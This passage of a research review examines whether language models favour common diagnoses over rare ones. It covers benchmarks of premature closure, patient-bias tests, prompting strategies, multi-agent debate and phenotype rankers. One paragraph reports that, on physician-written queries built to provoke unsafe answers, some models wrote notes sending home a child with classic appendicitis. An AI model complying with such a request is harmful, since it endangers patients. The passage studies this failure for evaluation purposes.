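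A patient usually has one correct diagnosis, but many diseases can be worth considering. If a patient has leg pain, a model that prefers typical answers might list five familiar causes, which would crowd out rarer ones. Asking the same model again would probably produce much the same five.

A simple calculation shows what this kind of narrowing can and can't explain. Suppose later training squares the odds between two diseases, which makes the leading answer more dominant:

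| Findings | Correct probability of McArdle disease | Probability after narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Second wind | 7% | 0.6% |
| Second wind and dark urine | 89% | 98% |

When the second wind is the only finding, McArdle disease falls below the 2% probability at which a test is worthwhile. With both findings, its probability rises because it was already the most likely diagnosis. This kind of narrowing can push a rare disease off the list, but it can't move a common disease above a rare one that the model already considered more likely. Changing the order would require a preference for familiar disease names regardless of the findings.

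No study seems to have tested either version on diagnosis, and Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal". A researcher could start by giving the four versions of the boy's case to the same model before and after its later training. If the model already ranks growing pains above McArdle disease when it has only learned to predict text, the later training can't be the original cause.

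## Do models commit to a diagnosis too early?

Language models often answer when they should ask for more information or decline to choose. In one recent test, five models picked a wrong option on about 70% of the exam questions that had no correct one. But studies of this problem rarely record whether the premature answer was a common disease, so they are better evidence that models answer too early than that common diagnoses crowd out rare ones.

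Suppose the boy's mother tells a model only that his legs ache. The odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of growing pains, so the model is right to put them first. But it would be wrong to stop there, without asking what happens when he runs or whether his urine is ever dark. A model that did stop there would still be right about 1,000 boys for every one it missed, so its accuracy would look excellent.

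A model could also diagnose McArdle disease from the same message, which would be hasty but wouldn't favour a common disease. Or it could ask every useful question and still rank growing pains first. A rare disease is most likely to go unexamined when a model both commits early and favours common diseases, because it then names the most likely disease without asking the question whose answer would have suggested a different one.

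### Exam questions with no correct option

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models abstain when they should. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of US medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. They did the same with 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, which draws on medical schools across Africa. They shuffled the altered and intact questions together and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate.

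They also tried a safety prompt, which told the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model chose an option when all of them were wrong:

| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
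| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

On average, the safety prompt cut the rate from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved most, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right, so part of its improvement came from abstaining more often overall. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions.

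These questions give a complete case description but leave out the correct answer, so they test how readily a model picks the best of the wrong options, not whether it commits before it has enough information. This is still relevant to rare diseases, because a model that hasn't thought of McArdle disease is also choosing from a list without the right answer.

Handler and colleagues didn't classify the models' choices as common or rare diseases. The altered questions are public, so another team could select those whose missing answer was a rare disease and count how often models chose a more common one.

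### Questions that leave out important details

Handler and colleagues ran a test closer to real conversations, using 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The models responded prematurely to 30% of the questions on average, ranging from 21% for GPT-5.4 to 45% for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5.4 was also the main judge of the answers, including its own, although its judgments agreed fairly well with a second model's.

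When a question lacked important details, the models answered prematurely 73% to 96% of the time if the problem seemed harmless, but 5% to 36% of the time if it might be urgent.

Handler and colleagues suggest that models notice explicit danger better than missing information, but they scored harmless-sounding and urgent questions by different rules. Any direct answer to a harmless-sounding question counted as premature if it didn't ask for more details, while an answer to an urgent question counted as premature only if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital without asking anything would pass. The real difference is therefore probably smaller than the reported one. Still, models seldom asked for more details when a question sounded harmless, as one about a boy with aching legs would.

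The safety prompt for these conversations told models to recommend immediate care in possible emergencies and to admit when they lacked information. It lowered the overall rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points. It didn't make the models more hesitant when a question already contained enough detail.

A better score here might not help someone with a rare disease. In one example, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with little context. Grok 3 first gave a detailed differential diagnosis with interim advice, which scored only 0.08 out of 1 on the physicians' criteria. With the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly and focused on getting the patient to a doctor, which raised the score to 0.75. The second answer may well be safer for a patient, but a doctor looking for an overlooked disease might have preferred the longer list.

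The models did worst on 191 queries that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. They complied or answered too confidently 78% of the time on average, and even with the safety prompt, every model did so in more than half of the cases. One query described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. A better differential wouldn't have prevented this, because the models failed to challenge an instruction.

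### Poor differentials but correct final diagnoses

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and ran each case three times. The models received information in stages, as a doctor would, and answered questions about possible diagnoses, then tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

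According to Mass General Brigham's press release about the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper reports, slightly more cautiously, that the failure rate for differentials "often" exceeded 80%.

Much of this gap comes from the scoring. Models had to select every answer that applied, and a response counted as a failure if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten diseases, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It would get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%.

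The paper's other figures suggest a smaller weakness. Overall accuracy across all question types was between 81% and 90%, and in a regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses.

The models also had far more information by the end, and they received each new stage of it even if they had failed the differential, much as in Wang's staged polychondritis cases. A model that never suggested McArdle disease would still receive the result of the test for it, whereas a clinician who hadn't considered the disease might not have ordered that test.

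Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their failure rate can't establish this, because selecting one disease too many counts as a failure, just as selecting only one does. They also left optional reasoning settings off, and they didn't report results by how rare the diseases were.

### When a model has to ask for test results

Premature diagnosis is easier to see when a model receives only the results it requests. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models this way on 20 complex cases of blood cancer and related diseases. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the final genetic results. At each turn, a model could request one piece of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

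| Round | Average number of requests | Share of available information obtained | Diagnosis fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 7.5 | 57% | 48.7% |
| Hospital tests | 4.2 | 57% | 44.6% |
| Final results | 1.8 | 26% | 41.6% |

In the last round, many models asked for one or two items and then answered without looking at genetic results that affect the choice of treatment. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the later rounds required a more exact diagnosis. Many answers that lost marks named the right broad disease but not its subtype.

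In one case, a 78-year-old man came to the emergency department in septic shock. He had a fever and a cough, but also worsening fatigue and a poor appetite. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any information. Its plan included a blood count, which would have shown leukaemia cells, but only as a step to take after the diagnosis.

The model was right to treat the infection urgently, but it didn't mention leukaemia, even though its instructions said the test was about blood diseases. It showed both failures, settling on a common illness and leaving a rare one unexamined. This result was not typical, since 22 other models identified acute leukaemia in the same round.

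Other models were too quick to favour a less common disease. A 70-year-old man with a dark lump on his ankle had a relapse of lymphoma. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred from his medicines that he had HIV, and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a much rarer cancer often linked to HIV. He didn't have HIV and was taking them to prevent infections after a transplant. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking also favoured Kaposi sarcoma.

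Braitsch and colleagues name premature closure, fixation on first impressions and stopping at the first plausible explanation as the main errors. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for these errors in 1,008 records of written reasoning from 17 models, and it found them in only 8.8%. That figure leaves out incomplete investigations and missed findings, so it probably understates how often models stopped too soon. The reasoning in 91% of the records reached a threshold for high quality, although average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56%.

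Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69). But stronger models may be better at both gathering information and diagnosing, so this doesn't prove that asking more questions would help.

### Making models wait

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of waiting. They divided 1,050 published cases into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them to a model one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three language models had marked the earliest point at which the findings ruled out the nine wrong diagnoses, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed.

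Feng and colleagues call a mismatch between this point and the moment a model answers "evidence-value misalignment". They found it in all nine models they tested, and switching on a model's reasoning mode made early answers much more common:

| Model | Early answers, reasoning off | Early answers, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 10.9% | 11.3% |
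| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 59.2% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 55.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |

The accuracy figures cover only the cases the model answered, and several are close to the 10% expected from guessing. In reasoning mode, the models may have treated each new finding as a request for an answer, which would be a problem with following the task more than with medical judgment. In Rao's study, by contrast, models built for reasoning did better than the others, but they received the next results regardless of their answers.

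Feng's standard for a timely answer is also strict. In the worked example, a boy with a second wind and dark urine has an 89% chance of McArdle disease, so that diagnosis should come first. Giving it would be premature by Feng's standard, because growing pains are still possible.

But when the researchers prevented the models from answering before the marked point, accuracy in the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. Some improvement was inevitable because the models had more evidence, but the size of the gain suggests that they were often able to recognise the disease and had answered before the useful findings arrived.

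Rearranging the findings before the marked point also changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons. Order affected doctors too in Mamede's experiment, where they were less accurate when misleading details came first.

Some models waited too long instead. In a test that counted unanswered cases as wrong, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in 11.3% of cases but never answered in 59.8%, so its accuracy was 34.2%. Feng and colleagues then added a system that looked up how to tell similar diseases apart and checked the supporting evidence before allowing an answer. Claude's accuracy rose to 85.3%, largely because it answered most cases. Four other models gained 12 to 26 percentage points.

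Feng and colleagues took their cases from journals, so the mix of diseases differs from that in an ordinary clinic. They didn't report whether the early answers favoured the more common of the ten diagnoses.

### Familiar patterns

A model may also answer too quickly because a case resembles one it often saw in training. To test this, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Each question pairs a familiar cue with a detail that makes the usual answer wrong. About half include an option to seek more information.

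One question describes a patient who was born without a brain and takes a blood thinner, a common cause of brain bleeds. GPT-4o still treated a brain bleed as possible. In another question, the blood pressure reading comes from an amputated limb, and o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead, which is impossible.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may do much better. *Medmarks* (2026), a newer suite of medical benchmarks, still includes the test.

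Kim and colleagues tested whether models can abandon a familiar pattern. This differs from testing whether they can prefer a rare disease to a common one, because a familiar pattern can also point to a rare disease. For example, a model trained on many exam questions about McArdle disease might name it whenever a patient mentioned dark urine after exercise.

Chen and colleagues describe three patterns in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B on MedEinst's paired cases that suggest how models hold on to a wrong answer. Sometimes a model never mentioned the decisive finding. In other cases it noticed the finding but chose the most likely disease without properly trying to rule that disease out, which is close to premature closure in doctors. More advanced models, such as GPT-5, also invented explanations to make a contradictory finding fit. Asking for more tests would help least in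 the last case, because the model could explain away the new results too.

### Patients who push their own explanation

If the boy's mother is convinced that he has growing pains, she might stress that he is growing fast and mention the dark urine only in passing. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much this kind of pressure affects a diagnosis.

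One study turned 1,273 MedQA questions into conversations with a simulated patient. In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a plausible wrong answer and emphasised the evidence for it, without leaving out the evidence against it. After three rounds, the model chose one of four options.

| Model | Accuracy, neutral patient | Accuracy, biased patient |
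|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

With the biased patient, between 47% and 81% of the models' errors matched the patient's wrong idea, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The models were therefore adopting the patient's explanation, not just erring at random.

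Warning the models about patient bias had inconsistent effects. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points.

Having a different model make the diagnosis usually helped more. When o1-mini, a reasoning model, read the finished conversation and chose the answer, accuracy with the biased patient rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models and fell by one point for GPT-4o. When o1-mini conducted the whole conversation itself, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% with the neutral patient to 85.1% with the biased one. Newer models may therefore lose much less accuracy with a biased patient than the six in the table.

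The simulated patients were also unusually stubborn, as Zuo and colleagues acknowledge, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary conversations. Pressure can also push a model towards a rare disease, for instance if the mother has read about McArdle disease online.

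## Does prompting for a wider differential help?

Rewording the prompt seems to help only a little, and GPT-4o did slightly worse when researchers asked it to list rare diseases separately. Systems that also change how a model questions the patient or weighs the answers have produced larger gains, and in one case the gain was greatest for rare diseases. But rare diseases are far more common in these tests than in a clinic, so the tests are a poor guide to how many false alarms a wider search would cause.

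The simplest change is to ask for more than one diagnosis. If a model ranks growing pains first and McArdle disease third, asking for five shows the doctor both. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the correct disease first in 37.6% of 498 rare-disease cases and included it among its first ten answers in 56.4%.

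A user can also ask a model to list rare or dangerous diseases separately, ask it what the leading diagnosis fails to explain, or have several copies of the model argue. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) suggests borrowing such techniques from efforts to reduce bias in doctors, although asking medical students to consider alternatives did not make them more accurate.

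The right remedy depends on what the model is doing wrong. If it is too sure of a wrong diagnosis, Hu and colleagues recommend calibrating its confidence better, and if it answers too soon, they recommend training it to recognise when to ask questions or abstain. They recommend widening the range of diagnoses only if the model systematically favours common ones. Prompting for a wider differential can still only bring out what the model has learned.

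### Better instructions for the same model

Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, compared two prompts on GPT-5.4. One was a basic prompt, and the other was a version that GPT-5.5 had optimised. The table shows Recall@1 on three sets of genetic disease cases:

| Cases | Basic prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
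| LIRICAL (370 cases) | 34.3% | 36.8% |
| Phenopacket Store, broad sample (573 cases) | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Phenopacket Store, diseases with no Orphanet match (150 cases) | 6.0% | 4.7% |

With the optimised prompt, the model solved about nine more LIRICAL cases and two fewer in the last group, which probably contains many recently described diseases. This would be expected if the model lacked knowledge of the rarest diseases. GPT-5.4 solved more than half of each set once it had medical databases and a procedure written with experts, so the cases were not hopeless. However, the optimised prompt was a general improvement, not specifically a request for a wider differential.

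A more specific comparison comes from *MoBayes*, in which Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, question simulated patients. They tried several prompts on three sets of 100 patients. The first two sets came from a collection covering 49 diseases and used different patient simulators, while the third came from exam questions. The table shows how often the model's first diagnosis was correct:

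| Prompt | First simulator | Second simulator | Exam cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 52% | 41% | 71% |
| Reason through a differential diagnosis | 42% | 37% | 40% |
| Reason in Bayesian terms | 60% | 41% | 63% |
| Choose from a list of all possible diseases | 40% | 45% | 40% |

The differential prompt did worse than ordinary step-by-step reasoning on all three sets. With 100 patients, a gap of a few points could be chance, but the 31-point gap on the exam cases is too large for that. Showing the model every possible disease didn't reliably help either. The researchers didn't break these results down by disease rarity, and a stronger model might respond differently.

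### Asking for rare diseases separately

*Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (Schumacher, Naik and Kannan, 2025) presents RareScale, which uses two models. A small model reads a conversation between a doctor and a patient and suggests up to five rare diseases. A larger model, such as GPT-4o, first lists five diagnoses of its own, then considers the suggestions and picks the best five overall, and it may discard all the rare candidates.

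The researchers trained the small model on simulated conversations about 575 diseases. An expert system, a program built on rules written by medical specialists, generated each patient's symptoms, and a language model turned them into a conversation. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 3,403 test conversations made in the same way:

| Source of the rare candidates | Correct disease in top five | Correct disease first |
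|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o itself | 52.7% | 26.0% |
| RareScale's small model | 74.4% | 33.1% |

The middle row is the fairest test of prompting alone. When GPT-4o generated its own rare disease suggestions, its accuracy fell by about four percentage points. The gain of nearly 18 points came from a model that had learned from the expert system, so RareScale gives GPT-4o new medical knowledge, although through a prompt.

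GPT-4o also dropped many good suggestions. The small model listed the exact disease in 88.8% of the conversations, so GPT-4o must have dropped it in at least one case in seven. Common diagnoses may have crowded it out, or GPT-4o may have been right to drop it. Medical students who checked a sample of the conversations had to assume that the patient had a rare disease and that a doctor had ruled out more common ones. They judged only whether the named disease was possible, so a disease could pass their check and still be too unlikely for the top five.

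The 18-point gain may not carry over to real patients, because the same expert system produced both the training and the test cases. Some of its "rare" diseases, such as shingles, are not rare. The test also couldn't measure how often RareScale would suggest a rare disease to someone with an ordinary illness such as a cold, because the expert system covers no such illnesses.

### Asking what doesn't fit

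A prompt could ask a model to look for findings that a common diagnosis doesn't explain, such as dark urine in a patient thought to have growing pains. Chen and colleagues used a similar prompt to build the paired cases in MedEinst. It gives a model the typical symptoms of two diseases and asks for the one phrase in the patient's story that fits the first but not the second. Another way to check whether a model used the evidence is to edit a finding and see how the model's confidence changes, as in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*.

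The most detailed test of this kind of questioning is by Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*. They had GPT-4o interview a simulated patient for up to 20 turns in each of 4,421 cases and then give a diagnosis. The full system asks for age and sex first, summarises the conversation as a clinical note, consults a panel of simulated specialists and looks for missing evidence. It also searches a medical database. Unlike RareScale's test, this one includes common diseases:

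| How common the disease is | Basic interview | MeDxAgent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (more than 1 in 100) | 56.3% | 61.1% | 4.8 |
| Uncommon | 55.4% | 64.5% | 9.1 |
| Rare (less than 1 in 2,000) | 37.1% | 49.0% | 11.9 |

The accuracy gap between common and rare diseases shrank from about 19 points to 12, and accuracy on common diseases didn't fall. Little of the overall gain came from new facts, since removing the database lowered accuracy across all cases only from 57.4% to 56.0%. Removing the summary lowered accuracy the most, by 3 points. Adding the summary also helped with rare diseases more than adding any other single component, perhaps because it gathers clues scattered through the conversation.

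The researchers told GPT-4o to ask questions that would distinguish between its three leading diagnoses, and the result depended heavily on when the instruction began to apply. Overall accuracy was 51.7% without the instruction, 52.8% when it applied from the tenth turn, and 34.7% when it applied from the second. A model that starts comparing growing pains with a muscle strain too early may never ask about the boy's urine.

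Looking for missing evidence on its own reduced accuracy from 52.8% to 50.6%, because the model tended to look for evidence that would confirm its leading diagnosis. It helped only as part of the full system, where the model had a more varied set of diagnoses to check.

The benefit may be smaller for newer models. MeDxAgent raised average accuracy by 10.3 points with GPT-4o, but only 2.3 with Grok 4.1 and 3.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2. On published case reports from PubMed, both newer models scored more than five points lower with MeDxAgent than with the basic interview. Sanghvi and colleagues break down the results by disease prevalence only for GPT-4o, so the large gain on rare diseases may not hold for current models.

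### Models that argue with each other

Yuan and colleagues had three models discuss each rare-disease case under a fourth, which supervised them and compiled the final list. Each "doctor" could read the whole conversation and revise its own list. In some runs all three were copies of one model, and in another they came from three companies:

| Model | Alone, Recall@1 | Three copies, Recall@1 | Alone, Recall@10 | Three copies, Recall@10 |
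|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 31.8% | 32.7% | 53.1% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 36.6% | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 33.3% | 55.4% | 57.1% |

The mixed team did better than any of these, with a Recall@1 of 39.3% and a Recall@10 of 61.4%. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a discussion between them can reinforce an error. Discussion between copies of Gemini made the list worse. Even the mixed team sometimes lost a correct answer that the best single model had found, because the other models agreed on a wrong one.

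MeDxAgent's panel had a similar problem. Its ten physicians were all GPT-4o with different instructions, and when several gave the same diagnosis, the system became overconfident and stopped asking questions too soon.

Agreement between models can also mislead doctors. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that models agree more often after consulting each other, but their agreement is less useful for deciding which cases to pass to a person. A diagnosis of growing pains from three copies of the same model is much less reassuring than the same diagnosis from three independent sources.

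*An LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Debate System for Mendelian Diseases* (2025) reports that debate identified disease-causing genes more accurately than a single agent did. But the debate included a separate data agent, so the gain may have come partly from extra information.

Combining diagnoses from several models may help even if the models don't discuss the case with each other. In RareLens, Chen and colleagues collected independent diagnoses from several models and trained a program to weigh them. The models produced an average of 26.7 different candidates per case, and their top-five lists had little in common. The combined system ranked the correct disease first in 65.5% of cases at the first visit, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5. All of these patients seem to have had rare diseases, so this test can't measure false alarms either.

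### Leaving the weighing to another program

If a model interprets the findings correctly but gives base rates the wrong weight, a separate program could do the weighing. In MoBayes, the language model only talks to the patient and turns each answer into a coded finding with a level of confidence, so "I think my urine was dark" counts for less than "it was dark". The separate program then applies Bayes' rule, using a table of how common each disease is and how often it causes each finding. It chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, and it names a disease once the probability passes a set threshold. If no disease passes the threshold within the allowed number of questions, it defers.

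Kesmen and colleagues compared MoBayes, using GPT-5.4-nano for the conversation, with the much larger GPT-5.4 working alone. They split the 49 simulated diseases into thirds by prevalence:

| Prevalence third | Patients | MoBayes, correct first diagnosis | GPT-5.4 alone, correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 20 | 90% | 55% |
| Middle | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| Least common | 13 | 69% | 54% |

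The difference in the least common third is nine patients against seven. "Rare" here also means the 16 least common of the 49 diseases, which may not be rare by the European definition. GPT-5.4 did just as badly on the most common third as on the least common, although the researchers attribute its weakness on the least common diseases to how seldom they appear in its training text.

MoBayes also had an advantage in knowledge, because its tables came from about a million records in the same simulated collection. To remove this advantage, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write the tables for 18 diseases. Overall accuracy was then 70% for MoBayes and 72% for GPT-5.4. On a score that combines accuracy on the answered cases with coverage, MoBayes did better than GPT-5.4 on rare diseases (84 against 75) and worse on common ones (83 against 95). The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated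 the test with Gemini 3.1.

This is some evidence that models encode more information about rare diseases than they use. But the simulation favoured MoBayes because it generated each finding independently within a disease, as MoBayes assumes, whereas real findings often occur together.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the real frequencies in the simulated data with equal starting probabilities for all 49 diseases. Accuracy rose from 62% to 77% in the least common third but fell from 76% to 65% in the middle third. Each change amounted to two patients, so overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Ignoring base rates in this way would probably do more harm than good in an ordinary clinic, where the least common diseases would make up much less than a quarter of the patients.

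MoBayes also can't diagnose anything missing from its tables. If they don't include McArdle disease, its probability is zero whatever the boy says.

### A separate warning at the first visit

A model could also answer the simpler question of whether a patient might have any rare disease, without widening the differential. *RareAlert* describes a tool for this, which later became the first step of RareLens. The tool uses only the patient's age, sex, history and physical examination. To build it, the researchers had ten language models rate the risk in each training case, trained a program to combine the ratings, and then trained one smaller model to reproduce the result.

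RareAlert flagged 77.8% of the rare cases in its test set and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others. About a quarter of the test patients had a rare disease, and 81.8% of the tool's warnings were correct. If only 1 in 100 patients had a rare disease and the tool flagged and cleared cases with the same accuracy, only about 11% of its warnings would be correct, falling to about 1% if 1 in 1,000 did.

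Asking a strong model directly may work almost as well as using RareAlert. RareAlert gave a randomly chosen rare case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-rare case 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for GPT-5. RareAlert's main advantage may be that a hospital can run it on its own computers.

The test cases may also be easier to tell apart than real patients. The researchers looked for rare diseases in published case reports and took many other cases from hospital records, so a model could guess some answers from the writing style.

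### What a wider net costs

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 patients visit a clinic, and 10 of them have an undiagnosed rare disease. Prompting for a wider differential raises the share of those 10 that doctors detect from 50% to 80%, so three more are diagnosed. If doctors also test 5% of the other 9,990 patients because of the longer lists of possible diagnoses, they will run about 500 extra tests, or about 167 for each additional diagnosis.

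The boy's example assumed that missing the disease was 50 times as bad as a needless test. By that standard, three extra diagnoses justify at most 150 needless tests, so the wider prompt would do more harm than good. The prompt would break even if it led to tests for only 1.5% of the other patients. In a specialist clinic where 10 of every 500 patients have a rare disease, testing 5% of the others would mean about eight needless tests per extra diagnosis, well below the limit of 50.

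Schumacher and colleagues warn that rare diseases are hard to rule out without expensive testing, and that even considering them adds to the mental toll. They suggest two ways to limit these burdens. A doctor could use RareScale only after treatment for a common illness has failed, when a rare disease has become more likely. Their example is Legionnaires' disease, which resembles flu or ordinary pneumonia, although waiting could be dangerous for a patient who has it. A doctor could also use RareScale's candidates to choose further questions for the patient. For the boy, that could mean asking about the colour of his urine before ordering any test.

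## Do retrieval and specialist tools help?

Retrieval and specialist tools help a lot with patients who have a rare disease. DeepRare, which combines a language model with search and other tools, ranked the correct disease first in about 57% of cases on average, compared with 33% for the best standalone model in the same tests. But most of these tools cover only rare diseases, so someone has to suspect a rare disease before using them. For example, they can't wrongly rank growing pains above McArdle disease, because growing pains aren't on their list.

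### How a phenotype ranker works

Geneticists had programs called phenotype rankers for matching patients to rare diseases long before language models. These rankers use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of over 18,000 abnormalities, arranged from general to specific. Curators use these terms to write a profile of each disease from the medical literature. A doctor or software codes the patient's findings in the same terms, and the ranker compares them with every profile.

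Specialist tools that rank diseases give more weight to unusual findings. The usual weight is a finding's "information content", the negative logarithm of the share of diseases that cause it. Phenomizer, a ranker from 2009, matches each of the patient's findings to the closest one in a disease's profile and averages the weights, giving partial weight when the two findings are only related. It then estimates how often a random set of findings would match the disease equally well. Another ranker, LIRICAL, calculates likelihood ratios, and Exomiser can combine the findings with the patient's DNA.

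The next table applies this kind of average to the boy with aching legs. It assumes a catalogue of 10,000 diseases, uses base-10 logarithms and gives no credit for partial matches. The counts are invented.

| Finding | Diseases that cause it | Weight | In growing pains profile? | In McArdle profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg pain | 1,000 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Dark urine | 100 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Second wind | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |

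If the boy mentions only leg pain and the second wind, McArdle disease scores 2.5 and growing pains score 0.5. The ranker puts McArdle disease first, although its probability at the family doctor's is only 7%. The weights come from the number of diseases that cause each finding. How common each disease is has no effect on the scores, which is the same as setting the weight on the prior to zero.

A ranker that uses likelihood ratios could include base rates, but it doesn't have to. LIRICAL reports both a likelihood ratio and a probability for each disease, and Jiang and colleagues treat the two as different units for the same ranking, as one would expect if every disease starts with the same prior.

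Ignoring prevalence is less of a problem when all the candidates are rare, and it lets a disease that few people have written about compete with a well-known one, as long as someone has curated a good profile of it. The ranker that Jiang and colleagues built was correct for 31.4% of the less rare cases and 25.6% of the ultra-rare ones, a much smaller drop than for any language model they tested.

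### Exomiser against language models

The largest direct comparison is *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*. Reese and colleagues took 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases from the Phenopacket Store, with an average of 16 coded findings per case. They gave the codes to Exomiser without any DNA data, and used a template to turn the same information into a prompt for seven language models. An answer counted as correct if it named the right group of closely related diseases, even if it gave no subtype. The table shows Exomiser, the best general model and the best medical model:

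| System | Correct disease first | In top three | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Exomiser normally uses DNA data as well, and is far more accurate when it does. Reese and colleagues cite a test in which it ranked the correct gene first for 82.6% of 4,877 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme.

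The language models in this comparison are now old, and newer ones seem to have overtaken Exomiser when neither has DNA data. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, Exomiser was correct for 21.2% of the less rare cases and 13.3% of the ultra-rare ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even with reasoning off, scored 48.2% and 18.6%. These scores aren't exactly comparable, because Exomiser ranks genes when it has no DNA data, while the language models name diseases.

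### Profiles written from the test cases

Tests may also have made rankers look better than they are. After a journal reports a patient with a very rare disease, one curator might enter the patient in the Phenopacket Store and another might add the patient's findings to the disease's HPO profile. A ranker later tested on this patient would be comparing the findings with a profile that already contains them.

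Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, measured how much this matters. In 74.6% of the cases they could check, at least one finding in the profile of the correct disease cited the paper that the case came from. In 19.6%, the whole profile depended on that paper. They then deleted every finding that had no other source and ran the rankers again on 2,227 test cases:

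| Ranker | Recall@1, full profiles | Recall@1, without the case's own paper |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomizer | 44.8% | 12.2% |
| LIRICAL | 48.7% | 17.2% |

Deleting any information should lower accuracy somewhat, so the researchers ran a control on 597 of the cases. Phenomizer's accuracy fell by 23 percentage points when they deleted findings that came only from the case's own paper, but it didn't fall when they deleted the same number of similar findings that had other sources.

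The corrected scores are probably too low, though. In 510 of the 2,227 cases, the deletion left the correct disease with no profile, so the ranker could not identify it. The next real patient with that disease would benefit from the published paper, particularly if it described several people. A ranker's accuracy on new patients therefore probably lies between the two columns. Among cases whose disease kept part of its profile, Phenomizer's accuracy still fell from 37.2% to 15.8%.

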